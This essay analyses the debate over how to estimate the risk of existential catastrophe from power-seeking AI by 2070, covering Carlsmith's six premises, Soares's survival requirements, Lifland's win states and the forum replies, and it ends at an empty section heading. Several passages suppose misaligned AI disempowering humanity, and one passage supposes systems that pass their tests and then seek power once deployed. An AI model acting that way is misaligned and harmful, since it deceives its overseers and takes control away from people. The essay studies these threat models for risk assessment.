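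Carlsmith did take the number of developers into account, so Lifland's objection has to be that readers don't give it enough weight. Lifland offered no evidence about what readers pictured when they filled in their probabilities. He saw some advantages in asking how to avoid catastrophe, and wanted people at least to make a second estimate based on goal states and reconcile it with the first, which would help show what they had pictured.

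### How good the safe state has to be

Carlsmith replied that the probability of reaching a nearly optimal future was too broad a target for his report, which was about power-seeking AI. An estimate of that probability would also have to account for other ways of falling short. Humans might use perfectly aligned AI to bring about something terrible, the future might turn out mediocre without any obvious catastrophe, or a disaster unrelated to AI might come first.

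Lifland's wording left room for this reply, because a universe full of value is a much more demanding goal than a world in which AI doesn't take over. Suppose, again only for illustration, that humanity has a 40% chance of a wonderful future, a 30% chance of a mediocre one under human control, a 20% chance of AI takeover and a 10% chance of some other disaster. The chance of missing a wonderful future is 60%, three times the chance of AI takeover. Subtracting the probability of a wonderful future from 100% and calling the remainder AI risk would badly overstate that risk, even if every individual estimate was sound.

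Carlsmith conceded that it matters how likely humanity is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy APS systems that disempower humans, and that his report could perhaps have been clearer that such a state is necessary. He still did not think that "win states" in a broader sense were the right focus.

Lifland then narrowed his proposal. He agreed that risks unrelated to AI were outside the project's scope and that his approach might make the work harder. But he argued that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them, whether or not those states are close to ideal. A dull or unjust world could be stable enough if it reliably kept anyone from deploying dangerous systems.

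This version answers most of Carlsmith's complaint about scope. It drops the requirement that the future be good but still requires every developer to be safe or restrained. It still needs to specify how stable a state must be, and for how long. A treaty that held until 2070 and then collapsed would prevent the catastrophe within Carlsmith's period, but it would not be a win condition in Lifland's sense.

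### What became of the "win state" forecasts

Lifland wrote that he or Samotsvety, a forecasting group he helped start, might publish forecasts in more of a "win state" form within a few months. These would probably have clarified his proposal, but they do not seem to have appeared.

The group had published AI forecasts shortly before his review. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no catastrophe prevented APS systems from arriving. The 11 forecasters' answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Most of them had at least read Carlsmith's report, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. But the forecast was about catastrophe, and Lifland published it without the forecasters' reasoning because they were short of time, so it doesn't show which safe states they had in mind.

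A few days later Lifland published something closer to what he would propose in the review. Posting as elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, he put the overall risk of existential catastrophe from AI at about 50% and divided the remaining half into three ways of succeeding:

- Alignment turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense safety work is enough (10%).
- Researchers solve it mainly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems but not much from governance (20%).
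- Researchers do the same kind of hard work, but governance and coordination slow development and give them much longer to study systems that are useful but not yet able to cause a catastrophe (20%).

Lifland adds the probabilities of these routes because they are alternatives, whereas the probabilities of Soares's requirements must be multiplied because all of them must hold. Each route still has its own requirements, and the third, for example, needs both successful coordination and successful research. Lifland seems to have started from a total of about 50% and then divided it among the routes, so we can't tell from the list whether thinking about success would have changed his total. The list also omits how many developers each route would have to restrain.

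In the 2023 interview, Lifland said that Samotsvety had spent one or two months forecasting existential risk from AI and was trying different ways of dividing up the risk, but had not finished. The forecasts were for a competition that Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) had launched the previous September in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. The fund's team later resigned after its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed, and Beckstead advised entrants to submit their work to an Open Philanthropy contest instead. The posts listed on Samotsvety's website include new forecasts of when AGI will arrive, from January 2023, and probabilities for several kinds of mass-casualty disaster, from October 2024, but no title up to that date mentions a win-state forecast.

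Lifland's later work has mostly taken the form of scenarios. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with four co-authors, is a detailed story of the coming years with two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. The co-authors meant it as a prediction and did not present it as a recommendation.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that Lifland also co-wrote, is much closer to his 2022 proposal. Its "Plan A" describes how humanity could avoid an AI catastrophe and reach a flourishing future. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project says superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030 in this scenario. The project recommends the plan and considers it plausible enough to aim for. Planned Obsolescence's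 *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal, in which the United States and China regulate advanced AI together so that neither has to fear the other will cut corners and race ahead.

That is essentially the intermediate state from Lifland's review, in which the major players slow down to make time for safety work. Plan A describes a route to a safe state but does not estimate the chance of reaching one. It also makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The 20-developer example suggests that this would make matters worse if each company still decided for itself what was safe to deploy, so the plan depends heavily on joint regulation holding all of them to the same standard.

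## Carlsmith's replies and the case for keeping a list of failures

The dispute about the form of the argument began before Soares or Lifland had published anything on it. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2021) invited comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers criticised and defended the six premises through May 2021. Carlsmith replied to several of them, and he also answered Soares point by point. His main defence was that some outcomes require several things to be true. He thought an AI catastrophe was one of them, so the number of conditions in the argument was not a matter of choice.

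### How many conditions an argument has

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggested that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness", the degree to which the conclusion really depends on several separate things all being true. Whoever writes the argument down should try not to overstate or understate that degree.

His example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery. This requires three unlikely and almost unrelated events, so the right method is to estimate the probability of each and multiply. Even at 1% each, which is far too generous, the product is one in a million, and nobody would blame that low figure on the multiple-stage fallacy.

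Soares's proposed check, a list of things that must all go right, does not work on this example, because losing the lottery, staying out of the sea or avoiding the lightning would each be enough to escape. An honest estimator therefore can't always match a conjunctive account of disaster with a conjunctive account of survival, and failing to do so doesn't show that the estimate of disaster is too low.

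Carlsmith thought some ordinary forecasts resemble the shark story, though less obviously, such as when someone describes in detail how a technology they don't control will develop over the next five years. But he added that if you did win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction knows something, and give the shark more than its usual probability.

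Carlsmith also warns in the report that compressing an argument into very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how much has to be true. Someone asked only whether AI will disempower humanity by 2070 might say 30% without considering whether people will want to build the dangerous kind of system, or whether they could contain one that misbehaved. He adds that a possible bias in one method of estimating does not show that another method is better.

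These replies refute any general rule against splitting an argument into steps, but they don't show that Carlsmith split this one correctly. He said that finding the right division takes "discriminating taste", and people with good taste can disagree, as he and Soares did. They can still examine the items one at a time, asking whether a catastrophe could happen without a given premise of Carlsmith's, or whether humanity could survive without a given requirement of Soares's. Carlsmith doubted that survival strictly needed everything on Soares's list, and his own premises need the same scrutiny.

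### Catastrophes that the premises miss

Carlsmith called his 5% a lower bound, but he did not think his premises missed many catastrophes. In his replies to Soares, he argued that the timelines premise requires little more than any such catastrophe would need. The last three premises (a trillion dollars of damage, the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and the loss of humanity's potential) are true in almost any scenario in which AI takes over.

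That leaves the second and third premises. People might build dangerous systems without strong incentives, or they might fail at alignment even if it is easy. Carlsmith did not think such cases made up close to half of the risk. When he asked Soares which cases he had in mind, Soares mainly named the accidental deployment of systems that nobody found attractive to deploy, and a general category of strange events that make some clause in the premises false.

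If the six premises cover only half of the risk, a 5% product implies a total risk of 10%, and if they cover a third, it implies 15%. In the forum thread, Carlsmith asked for scenarios outside his premises that might plausibly account for more than two-thirds of the total, and said he had not yet heard strong candidates. Missing scenarios alone would raise 5% to Soares's 77% only if the premises missed about 94% of the risk. Soares did not claim that, though he thought other routes would add somewhat to his 77%.

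Carlsmith's numbers also fit his statement in the report that learning that a premise was false would leave him much less worried, at least about the next half-century. He thinks there is about a 95% chance that at least one premise is false, and he would add one or two percentage points of risk for such cases. By his numbers, the risk if a premise is false is therefore only 1% or 2%, compared with 6% or 7% overall.

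Carlsmith's estimate of the missing share still depends on the cases he could think of. The likelihood of Soares's strange events is hard to estimate because nobody can list them in advance. A reader who expects many surprises has some reason to add more than two points, but should also expect surprises that prevent a catastrophe.

### Three steps and many sources of hope

Soares preferred the three-premise version to the six-premise one, but thought it would probably also push the estimate down. Carlsmith replied that even the intuitive argument has at least two stages, since AI has to arrive and everyone has to die as a result. He thought three was about the minimum: AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real and non-trivial problem, and people fail to solve it and die.

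Carlsmith thought reasonable people could be uncertain about the premises for largely separate reasons. For example, someone might expect advanced AI within ten years and also expect it to be easy to control. He said the charge that he had artificially stretched such a short argument "rings false".

The arithmetic partly supports him. Answering 50% to each of the three premises would have given him 12.5%, well over twice the 4.55% he reached, so a habit of giving middling answers can't by itself explain his low total. Reaching 77% requires an average of about 92% per step.

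Soares gave the premise about timelines 85% where Carlsmith gave it 65%, which multiplies the risk by 1.3. He gave the premise about the difficulty of alignment 95% rather than 35%, which multiplies the risk by 2.7. He also gave 95% rather than 20% to the premise that deployed misaligned systems would cause an existential catastrophe, which multiplies the risk by nearly 5. This last gap is too large to be explained by Carlsmith lowering his estimate to seem modest.

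But Carlsmith had tried to make his lists agree, so any error in the long one may also be in the short one. His 20% estimate covers roughly the same claims as the last three premises of the long list, whose probabilities multiply to 24.7%. An estimate from someone who had never seen the six premises would be a better test.

Soares had guessed that Carlsmith was approaching the subject from some angle that was foreign to him. Carlsmith thought the explanation was less exotic. He gave more weight than Soares did to a favourable answer on many separate matters:

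- how easy alignment is
- when advanced AI arrives
- how suddenly its abilities grow
- whether most important AI systems lack the APS properties
- how hard it is for one system to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else
- how competent societies are, or how usefully overcautious
- how well people correct failures
- whether the whole discussion rests on some confusion

As an example of the last item, Carlsmith suspected that thinking of AI systems as rational agents pursuing a goal might be misguided in some hard-to-anticipate way. His report avoids the formal language of goal maximisation, but he thought it might still make similar assumptions. As a result, he put real probability on "no" for many premises where Soares was above 90%, and wrote that "this adds up".

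Suppose there are eight independent sources of hope, each with a 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe on its own (the numbers are invented). The chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, so someone can be fairly confident of survival without being confident in any particular reason for it. If each source has only a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 34%.

This calculation assumes that each hope is enough by itself, but only some of Carlsmith's are. If nobody ever builds APS systems, the disaster he describes can't happen. But gradual progress helps only if people use the extra time well, and a competent government can't enforce a safety method that nobody has found. If two hopes with a 20% chance each must both come true, they contribute only 4%. Carlsmith did not separate the hopes that are enough alone from those that work only in combination, so his reply explains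 why his estimate is low but doesn't show that a low estimate is justified.

### A version that asks who is right

Carlsmith also offered Soares a different argument with only two steps. The first is that AGI arrives by 2070. The second is that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are right to think the chance of doom is above some figure X if it does. Carlsmith left X blank and gave no probabilities.

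This is an argument from deference, since it is based on how far to trust certain people rather than on examining their reasons one by one. It has an advantage over a longer list when those reasons tend to be right or wrong together. For example, someone who came to accept MIRI's general view of AI would probably raise several of the six probabilities at once.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI has a 65% chance of arriving by 2070, and that the risk given AGI is 90% if MIRI is right and 5% if MIRI is wrong.

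| Chance that MIRI is right | Implied risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 31% |

A reader who gives MIRI only a 30% chance of being right ends up with about four times Carlsmith's original estimate. The result also depends on the risk if MIRI's 90% estimate is wrong. The two-step sketch omits this risk, which isn't necessarily zero.

It is also unclear what it would mean for MIRI to be right about a probability. Carlsmith raised this difficulty about Soares's three requirements, and he disliked statements such as "I'm 50% confident that my probability should be above 80%". He suggested asking instead what he would believe after a set amount of further thought. The question of whether to defer to MIRI then becomes how likely he is to agree with them after, for example, another year of study. Someone who answers 30% should already have raised their estimate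 somewhat, because their probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later.

Deference also requires a reason for choosing these experts over others, and commenters in the forum thread had already disagreed about that. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, said he had guessed in 2017 that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations put the chance of a catastrophe from unsolved technical problems above 10%. He complained that the careers charity 80,000 Hours had given a range of 1% to 10% that year without telling readers that it disagreed with most specialists. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted the 80% claim and offered to bet against it.

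In reply to Bensinger, Carlsmith said that the claim conflicted somewhat with his evidence about researchers outside MIRI. He cited Toby Ord's estimate of 10% by 2100 and two surveys, from 2008 and 2017, with results of about 5%. He did not think AI safety researchers deserved the kind of deference that climate scientists do, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. Another commenter, Max Daniel, agreed that this selection could inflate the field's estimates, but pointed out that the people who noticed the danger early might be better judges of it. The same two-step argument can support a risk close to Carlsmith's 5% or one several times higher, depending on which of these accounts a person believes.

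Carlsmith said that Soares's three-requirement example was helpful, and so was the general idea of comparing conjunctive accounts of both outcomes. He asked for other formulations and wanted to work out one he could endorse. He was also considering raising his fifth probability, because a world in which misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to go on to full disempowerment than he had estimated. But he still believed that the right remedy depends on the particular argument.

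### The forum thread

Bensinger began the main exchange in the thread on 30 April 2021. He pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe is a 95% chance of no catastrophe, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". It seemed to him that AI would disempower humanity by 2070 unless something surprisingly good happened, though he thought there was a decent chance of such surprises. He argued that someone who carefully studies a true claim should not end up 94% sure that it is false. Such a result would suggest a fault in the method, not just ordinary error.

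Bensinger saw one obvious reply, that an event you thought unlikely can happen without your method being at fault. Suppose an urn contains equal numbers of balls in seventeen colours. You could study it for years and still give the next ball only a 1 in 17 chance of being magenta. That is about 6%, which happens to be Carlsmith's figure after his small upward adjustment. Bensinger therefore needed to show that careful study should be able to reveal an AI catastrophe in advance, unlike the magenta ball.

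Carlsmith took the worry about overconfidence seriously and said that 5% might be too low, though he thought it might equally be too high. But he wasn't persuaded by the general argument that it is strange to be so confident that a particular thing won't kill or disempower everyone. He thought people have to look at the evidence for the particular thing, and he had written the report to do that.

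On 1 May Bensinger argued that 5% is no less extreme than 95%, since both are very confident predictions. A commenter called Pablo had asked for Bensinger's own probability, and he gave a conditional one. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 95% on two conditions. The first AI systems able to match the best human thinkers in at least two largely unrelated hard sciences would have to be about as hard to understand as the leading systems of 2020, and nothing could have upended the world order by then. He thought both conditions likely but had no equally stable estimate without them. His figure has no deadline, so it doesn't directly contradict Carlsmith's 5% by 2070, but it shows that he had much less hope than Carlsmith once such systems exist.

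On 3 May, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, rejected Bensinger's comparison of 5% and 95%. He wrote that a specific event happening and it not happening are not symmetrical possibilities, because most events as specific as AI outmanoeuvring humans and permanently disempowering them don't occur. He argued that people take this one seriously only because somebody has offered a special argument for it, so they need to ask how likely that argument is to be correct.

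Christiano called the argument "a brittle and conjunctive thing". For its conclusion to hold, humans have to be able to build such an AI by the relevant date and decide to build it, and the AI then has to try to disempower them even though they have an obvious reason to prevent this. But he did not think every step deserved a moderate probability. He considered the incentive to build powerful AI very strong, and thought people should be willing to give high probabilities to highly probable things. He also allowed that some other argument might explain several of the steps together, in which case people should discuss that argument instead. He concluded that the typical MIRI staff member was overconfident about many of the steps.

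A day earlier, Gregory Lewis had defended the method, drawing on his experience as a forecaster. He said that better forecasters often break a question into conditional steps, although the longest chain he could remember using had four. In his account, people predicting world events tend to overestimate the chance of something dramatic. For instance, when they hear of a clash between two countries, they raise their estimate of the chance of war too much. Asking what would have to happen for the clash to lead to war usually lowers that estimate.

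On this account, a lower answer may be a correction rather than the sign of error Soares took it to be. But Lewis was describing habits in geopolitical forecasting, where people can learn from many similar cases, and he gave no data. A list of routes to an event can also make it seem too likely, and Lewis was unsure whether a list of requirements is more likely to mislead.

Ben Pace also doubted the method, because he couldn't think of an important insight that anyone had reached by giving probabilities to six steps. He contrasted it with the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who he thought usually takes one simple argument and tests it from many directions. Carlsmith replied that he had the humbler aim of evaluating an existing argument that influences how people spend a lot of money and effort. Carlsmith also thought that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contains a multi-step argument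 for catastrophe, in which superintelligence arrives, take-off is fast, one system gains a decisive advantage, and that system is misaligned and pursues power. Bostrom doesn't give the steps probabilities, so readers can't tell how likely he thinks the catastrophe is.

The failure list has a real benefit because it lets people find out where they disagree. Carlsmith predicted that most critics would dispute the premises themselves, and that few would accept his individual probabilities and object only to multiplying them. Soares did dispute the premises, though he also objected to the multiplication. But this works only if people give probabilities they actually believe. If the format makes someone too cautious at every step, the list will also record disagreements that the format partly caused.

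### Which outcome needs a special argument

Christiano and Bensinger disagreed about the default, meaning what we should expect without a special reason to expect otherwise. Christiano's point about specific events is a good reason to start with doubt, but it can't settle the disagreement, because safety can be described as a specific event too. "Humans build agents more capable than themselves and keep control of them indefinitely" is no less specific than a description of takeover. But humanity can also avoid takeover in many other ways, including by never building such agents.

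Bensinger quoted an essay by Yudkowsky that discusses the physicist Enrico Fermi. Fermi gave a 10% chance to the "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons and so make a chain reaction possible. Yudkowsky argued that nothing in the physics of the time justified such a low figure, because a chain reaction was the natural projection from what physicists already knew. Anyone who thought it impossible was implicitly predicting some new physical fact. A specific and momentous event can therefore still be the default outcome.

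The example shows that a case for catastrophe as the default would need a well-tested theory that implies it. Nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the physics of the 1930s. Yudkowsky also chose a possibility that came true, and a fair test of his approach would include the projected technologies that failed.

The history of other species might support a more general argument. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, and many writers attribute this to human intelligence. In the report, Carlsmith calls the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will shape many parts of the process that produces AI. The comparison gives us a reason to be careful about building agents more intelligent than we are, but it does not show that losing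 control of them is the normal result.

Bensinger had asked what additional evidence we would expect to see if doom were likely. Shah answered on 8 May with examples of how the world might look:

- People would pursue money and power much more single-mindedly. They would take holidays only to recover for more work, and nearly always leave inheritances with conditions that served their own aims.
- People would be far worse at coordinating. A nuclear war would have followed the Second World War, aeroplanes would crash more often, and unions would never have worked.
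- The economy would reward general ability over specialisation, so universities would not have separate subjects.

Our world doesn't look like this, which Shah took as some evidence against doom. He had not thought about the list for long, and he did not deny that there was already evidence for doom, such as the poor response to Covid-19. His examples about coordination seem the most useful, because the same governments and companies may have to manage AI. How people spend their holidays is much weaker evidence about a system trained to pursue an objective.

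Carlsmith said he would raise his estimate if the reasons for optimism in his report turned out to be weaker than he thought, for example if dangerous systems proved tempting to deploy or if people failed to learn from early accidents. He would also raise it if a body of experts as well established as climate scientists, with comparably good models, agreed on a much higher risk. The same would be true if people with a record of correctly predicting this kind of catastrophe decades ahead now predicted this one.

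These last two standards would be very hard to meet for a disaster that has never happened, so the lack of such a body of experts, or of such a record, is weak evidence that the risk is low.

Carlsmith also thought Bensinger might be asking too much of any method. Suppose Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. We should doubt his next one, even though the world may look exactly as it does now if that prediction is going to be right. A sound method can give a low probability to something that then happens. It would be a bad sign only if the method kept giving low probabilities as relevant evidence accumulated.

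Readers can check this using the six premises. When a premise comes true, its probability becomes 1 and no longer lowers the product, so multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the remaining premises gives a new estimate.

| Premises already known to be true | Risk implied by Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| APS systems are feasible | 8% |
| There are also strong incentives to build them | 10% |
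| Safe systems are also much harder to build than tempting, dangerous ones | 25% |
| Misaligned systems have also done over $1 trillion of damage | 38% |
| They have also permanently disempowered nearly everyone | 95% |

On these numbers, catastrophe becomes more likely than not only after people have permanently lost control. Carlsmith calls the situation after a trillion dollars of damage dire, but he still leaves a better than even chance of recovery. Bensinger thought catastrophe was the default long before that point. The two therefore disagree about what people will find when they try to build safe systems, and what they will do when some of those systems fail. Evidence on both questions can accumulate before 2070.

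If ordinary training regularly produced systems that passed their tests and then sought power once deployed, and developers kept releasing them because they were profitable, anyone who expected a good outcome would need a special reason, such as a new technique or an effective treaty. If developers instead found and corrected such behaviour through several large increases in AI's abilities, those who predicted disaster would have to explain why the next increase would be different. How the steps came true would also matter. If APS systems arrived very early, for example, researchers would have had less time to prepare, and the probabilities of the later steps should probably be higher than those in the table.

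### Carlsmith's later estimate and shorter version

In the report's May 2022 notes, Carlsmith puts his estimate at more than 10% but does not explain the increase or give new probabilities for the six premises. In the abstract and introduction, he attaches the new figure to the 5% product. In the section on probabilities, he describes it as his overall estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, so 6% or 7% would be the fairer comparison.

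Very different changes to the six probabilities could have produced the increase. Raising only the fifth, from 40% to 78%, would bring the product to 10%. So would much smaller increases to each of the first five, from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%. The increase shows that Carlsmith came to think 5% was too low, as Soares and Bensinger had argued, but it doesn't show that he accepted their explanation of why.

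Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection that Thorstad co-edited. Thorstad's 2026 paper still presents the argument as a list of failures.

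## What the rewriting changes in the arithmetic

Soares's list of requirements differs from the negation of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith's six premises together imply a catastrophe, so negating the argument yields only the claim that at least one premise is false. In the forum thread on Carlsmith's draft, Gregory Lewis observed that "do all the premises hold?" and "does at least one fail?" are roughly equivalent ways to frame the question, so they must give matching probabilities. Soares's three requirements (20 years to prepare, fairly easy alignment and a competent research culture) are different events from the six premises, and his example adds the claim that humanity needs all three. That claim changes the outcome in futures where some things go well and others go badly.

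### Mixed outcomes

Suppose that six steps matter and that each independently has a 50% chance of going well. There are 64 equally likely combinations:

| Steps that go badly | Combinations out of 64 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 6 |
| Two | 15 |
| Three | 20 |
| Four | 15 |
| Five | 6 |
| All six | 1 |

Of the 64 equally likely combinations, one has every step going well and one has every step going badly. The other 62 are mixed. Someone who thinks a catastrophe takes six failures counts all 62 as survival and puts the chance of survival at 63/64, or 98.4%. Someone who thinks survival takes six successes counts them as catastrophe and puts that chance at 1/64, or 1.6%. The two agree about every step but disagree about what a mixed outcome leads to, and that can't be worked out from the six probabilities.

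The problem remains even with greater confidence in each step. If every step has a 90% chance of going well, all six go well 53% of the time and all six go badly one time in a million. In the other 47% of cases, some steps go well and others go badly. The risk of catastrophe is therefore one in a million if all six steps must go badly to cause it, but nearly one in two if a single bad step is enough.

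Each of Carlsmith's premises assumes the earlier ones hold, so some combinations of success and failure make no sense. If nobody can build APS systems, for example, we can't ask whether the deployed ones will seek power. But Carlsmith's total still depends heavily on mixed outcomes, in which some premises hold and others fail. Of his 94.9% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, 35 percentage points come from futures in which APS systems don't become feasible by 2070. The other 60 points come from futures in which they do, but something later prevents the disaster. About 8 of those 60 points come from futures in which misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage and people still avoid permanent disempowerment. Soares, who expected AI's power to do harm to grow abruptly, foresaw very few futures of that kind.

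Some mixed outcomes end in catastrophe even though one of Carlsmith's premises is false. The commenter reallyeli asked Carlsmith about a future in which society at large finds alignment easy, but a "crazy teenager" builds a misaligned APS system in a basement without any precautions. Carlsmith's third premise is false here because safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones, so the 5% does not include any catastrophe the teenager causes.

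An estimator can avoid treating all mixed outcomes alike by deciding where each one leads. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this with four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. After a takeover, humanity comes through only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. The chance that the AI fails one of these two tests is p₃, and p₄ is the chance that it passes that test but fails the other, given that it passed the first. This gives

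p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the risk is 3/16, or 18.75%. It would be 6.25% if doom required all four steps to go wrong, and 93.75% if survival required all four to go right. The result falls between these figures because the formula combines both rules. Humanity is safe if transformative AI never arrives or never takes over, but once AI has taken over, a failure at either of the two remaining steps is enough for doom.

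### Floors and ceilings

Multiplying the probabilities in a list gives the chance that everything on it happens. What that says about catastrophe or survival depends on a further claim about the list:

| Claim about the list | What the product gives |
|---|---|
| The failures are together enough for catastrophe | The lowest possible chance of catastrophe |
| Every catastrophe involves all the failures | The highest possible chance of catastrophe |
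| Survival needs every one of the successes | The highest possible chance of survival |
| The successes are together enough for survival | The lowest possible chance of survival |

If all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, a catastrophe occurs, because the sixth is that humanity's disempowerment is a catastrophe. So if his probabilities are right, the risk of catastrophe is at least 5.1%. In Soares's example, every requirement must be met for survival, so if the example's probabilities are right, the chance of survival is at most 22.5%.

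Both limits can hold at once. If the true risk were 80%, it would be above Carlsmith's floor of 5.1%, and the 20% chance of survival would be below the 22.5% ceiling. The 5.1% would then be correct but nearly useless, because more than nine-tenths of the risk would come from futures in which at least one of the six premises is false. Similarly, a cautious person might assign 50% to each of three failures and 50% to each of three requirements, which gives 12.5% for catastrophe and 12.5% for survival. These answers contradict each other only if she treats both as complete estimates. As limits, they imply a risk of at least 87.5%, and she would have to believe that at least 75 percentage points of it come from catastrophes that her list of failures leaves out.

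Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for the catastrophes his list misses. He therefore relies on two claims in the table. The first is that his premises together are enough for catastrophe, which makes 5.1% a floor. The second is that nearly every catastrophe would involve all of them, which lets him use an estimate close to that floor. A critic can accept the first claim and still dispute the estimate by rejecting the second.

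*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this division explicitly, splitting existential risk into the part that passes through one specified catastrophe caused by AI and the part that doesn't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of control. It states that anyone who leaves out the second part must explicitly assume its probability is zero. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two is his estimate of a similar second part, for power-seeking AI by 2070.

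With f as the chance of catastrophe when at least one premise is false, the whole risk from power-seeking AI is

P(catastrophe) = 5.1% + 94.9% × f

Carlsmith's own f is about 1% or 2%. If f were 10%, the total would be 14.6%. For the total to reach the 77.5% that Soares's example implies, f would have to be about 76%.

A success list needs a different kind of support, because each item must be shown to be necessary for human survival. One way is to make this true by definition. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways that AI could be involved in killing all or almost all humans. They ask whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intended it. This gives five pathways, and they call it a tautology that preventing all five is "logically necessary for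 human survival".

Humanity must prevent every disaster on that list, but the list doesn't include any way to prevent them. A reader learns much more from Soares's requirements about what might save humanity, such as time and a competent research culture. Those requirements are also easier to dispute, because people can imagine surviving without one of them.

### What happens if humanity misses a requirement

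In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith wrote that the result of the three-requirement argument depends mainly on the probability that humanity needs all three, which "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". For example, humanity might survive even if AI arrives within 20 years, and a research community that is not very competent might still solve a fairly easy version of the alignment problem.

He also couldn't tell what "the probability that you need all three" meant. It might mean the probability that he should put doom at about 100% if any of the three is missing. But he already gave some chance of survival in those cases, so he didn't know what the "should" referred to.

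A standard rule of probability avoids the puzzle. Humanity either meets all the requirements or misses at least one, so

P(survival) = P(all met) × P(survival | all met) + P(not all met) × r

The vertical bar means "given that", and r is the chance that humanity survives if it fails to meet at least one requirement. This is an ordinary conditional probability about the world, like the ones Carlsmith assigned to his premises, so estimating it doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability that one of their own probabilities is correct. If humanity must meet all three requirements to survive, r is zero.

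Soares's illustrative numbers give a 22.5% chance of meeting all three requirements. If humanity is then certain to survive, its overall chance depends on r as follows:

| Chance of survival if a requirement is missed (r) | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 25% | 42% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 93.5% | 95% |

Carlsmith's objection can therefore make a large difference. Someone who accepts all of Soares's numbers, but thinks humanity has an even chance when it misses a requirement, should think it more likely than not to survive. But an overall chance of 95% requires r, the chance of survival when a requirement is missed, to be about 93.5%, even if survival is certain when humanity meets every requirement. If meeting them all gave only a 90% chance, r would have to be 96.5%. Missing a requirement would then improve humanity's prospects, which makes no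 sense for requirements like time and competence. So anyone who accepts both the 22.5% chance of meeting all three requirements and a 95% chance of survival has to put r between 93.5% and 95%, which means thinking that the requirements hardly matter.

The formula can also account for uncertainty about whether humanity needs all three. Suppose an estimator thinks that, in futures where humanity misses a requirement, there is a 50% chance that AI is so dangerous that any such gap is fatal, and that otherwise humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. Her r is then half of 80%, or 40%, and her overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival is 53.5%. She is unsure how dangerous AI is, which is a fact about the world, so she can average over the possibilities as she would for any other uncertain fact.

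It helps to ask how many requirements humanity would miss. If Soares's three probabilities are treated as independent, the futures divide like this:

| Requirements missed | Share of futures |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% |
| One | 45% |
| Two | 27.5% |
| All three | 5% |

The most common result, at 45%, is that exactly one requirement is missing. Only the 20 years of preparation are missing in 22.5% of all futures, and only a competent research culture is missing in 15%. These resemble the two cases Carlsmith raised. If humanity always survived both, its overall chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to 60%. If it survived them half the time, the figure would be about 41%.

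To reach 95% on these numbers, humanity would have to survive every future except the 5% in which it misses all three requirements. It would have to survive even when alignment is hard and researchers have had little time to work on it. Carlsmith's two examples give good reason to reject 22.5% as a ceiling, but they don't support a figure close to his own estimate. For that, he would also have to dispute the 50%, 75% and 60%, or identify a large group of futures in which the requirements don't matter.

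Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg split probabilities in a similar way in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), according to whether the argument behind an estimate is sound. They point out that an expert's calculated risk of a disaster is the risk *given* that the expert's argument is sound. If the chance that the argument is flawed is much larger than the calculated risk, the estimate is suspect. Their test case is the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

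A six-step argument about the next half-century could easily have more than a 5% chance of containing a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that the argument has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed, and that the risk is 5% if it is sound and 30% if it isn't. The overall risk is then 10%. But a flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, so Ord and colleagues' method raises an estimate like Carlsmith's only for someone who has reason to expect a higher risk if the argument fails. The true figure can't be far below a tiny estimate, so a correction to a tiny estimate is much more likely to be upward.

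### The futures without APS systems

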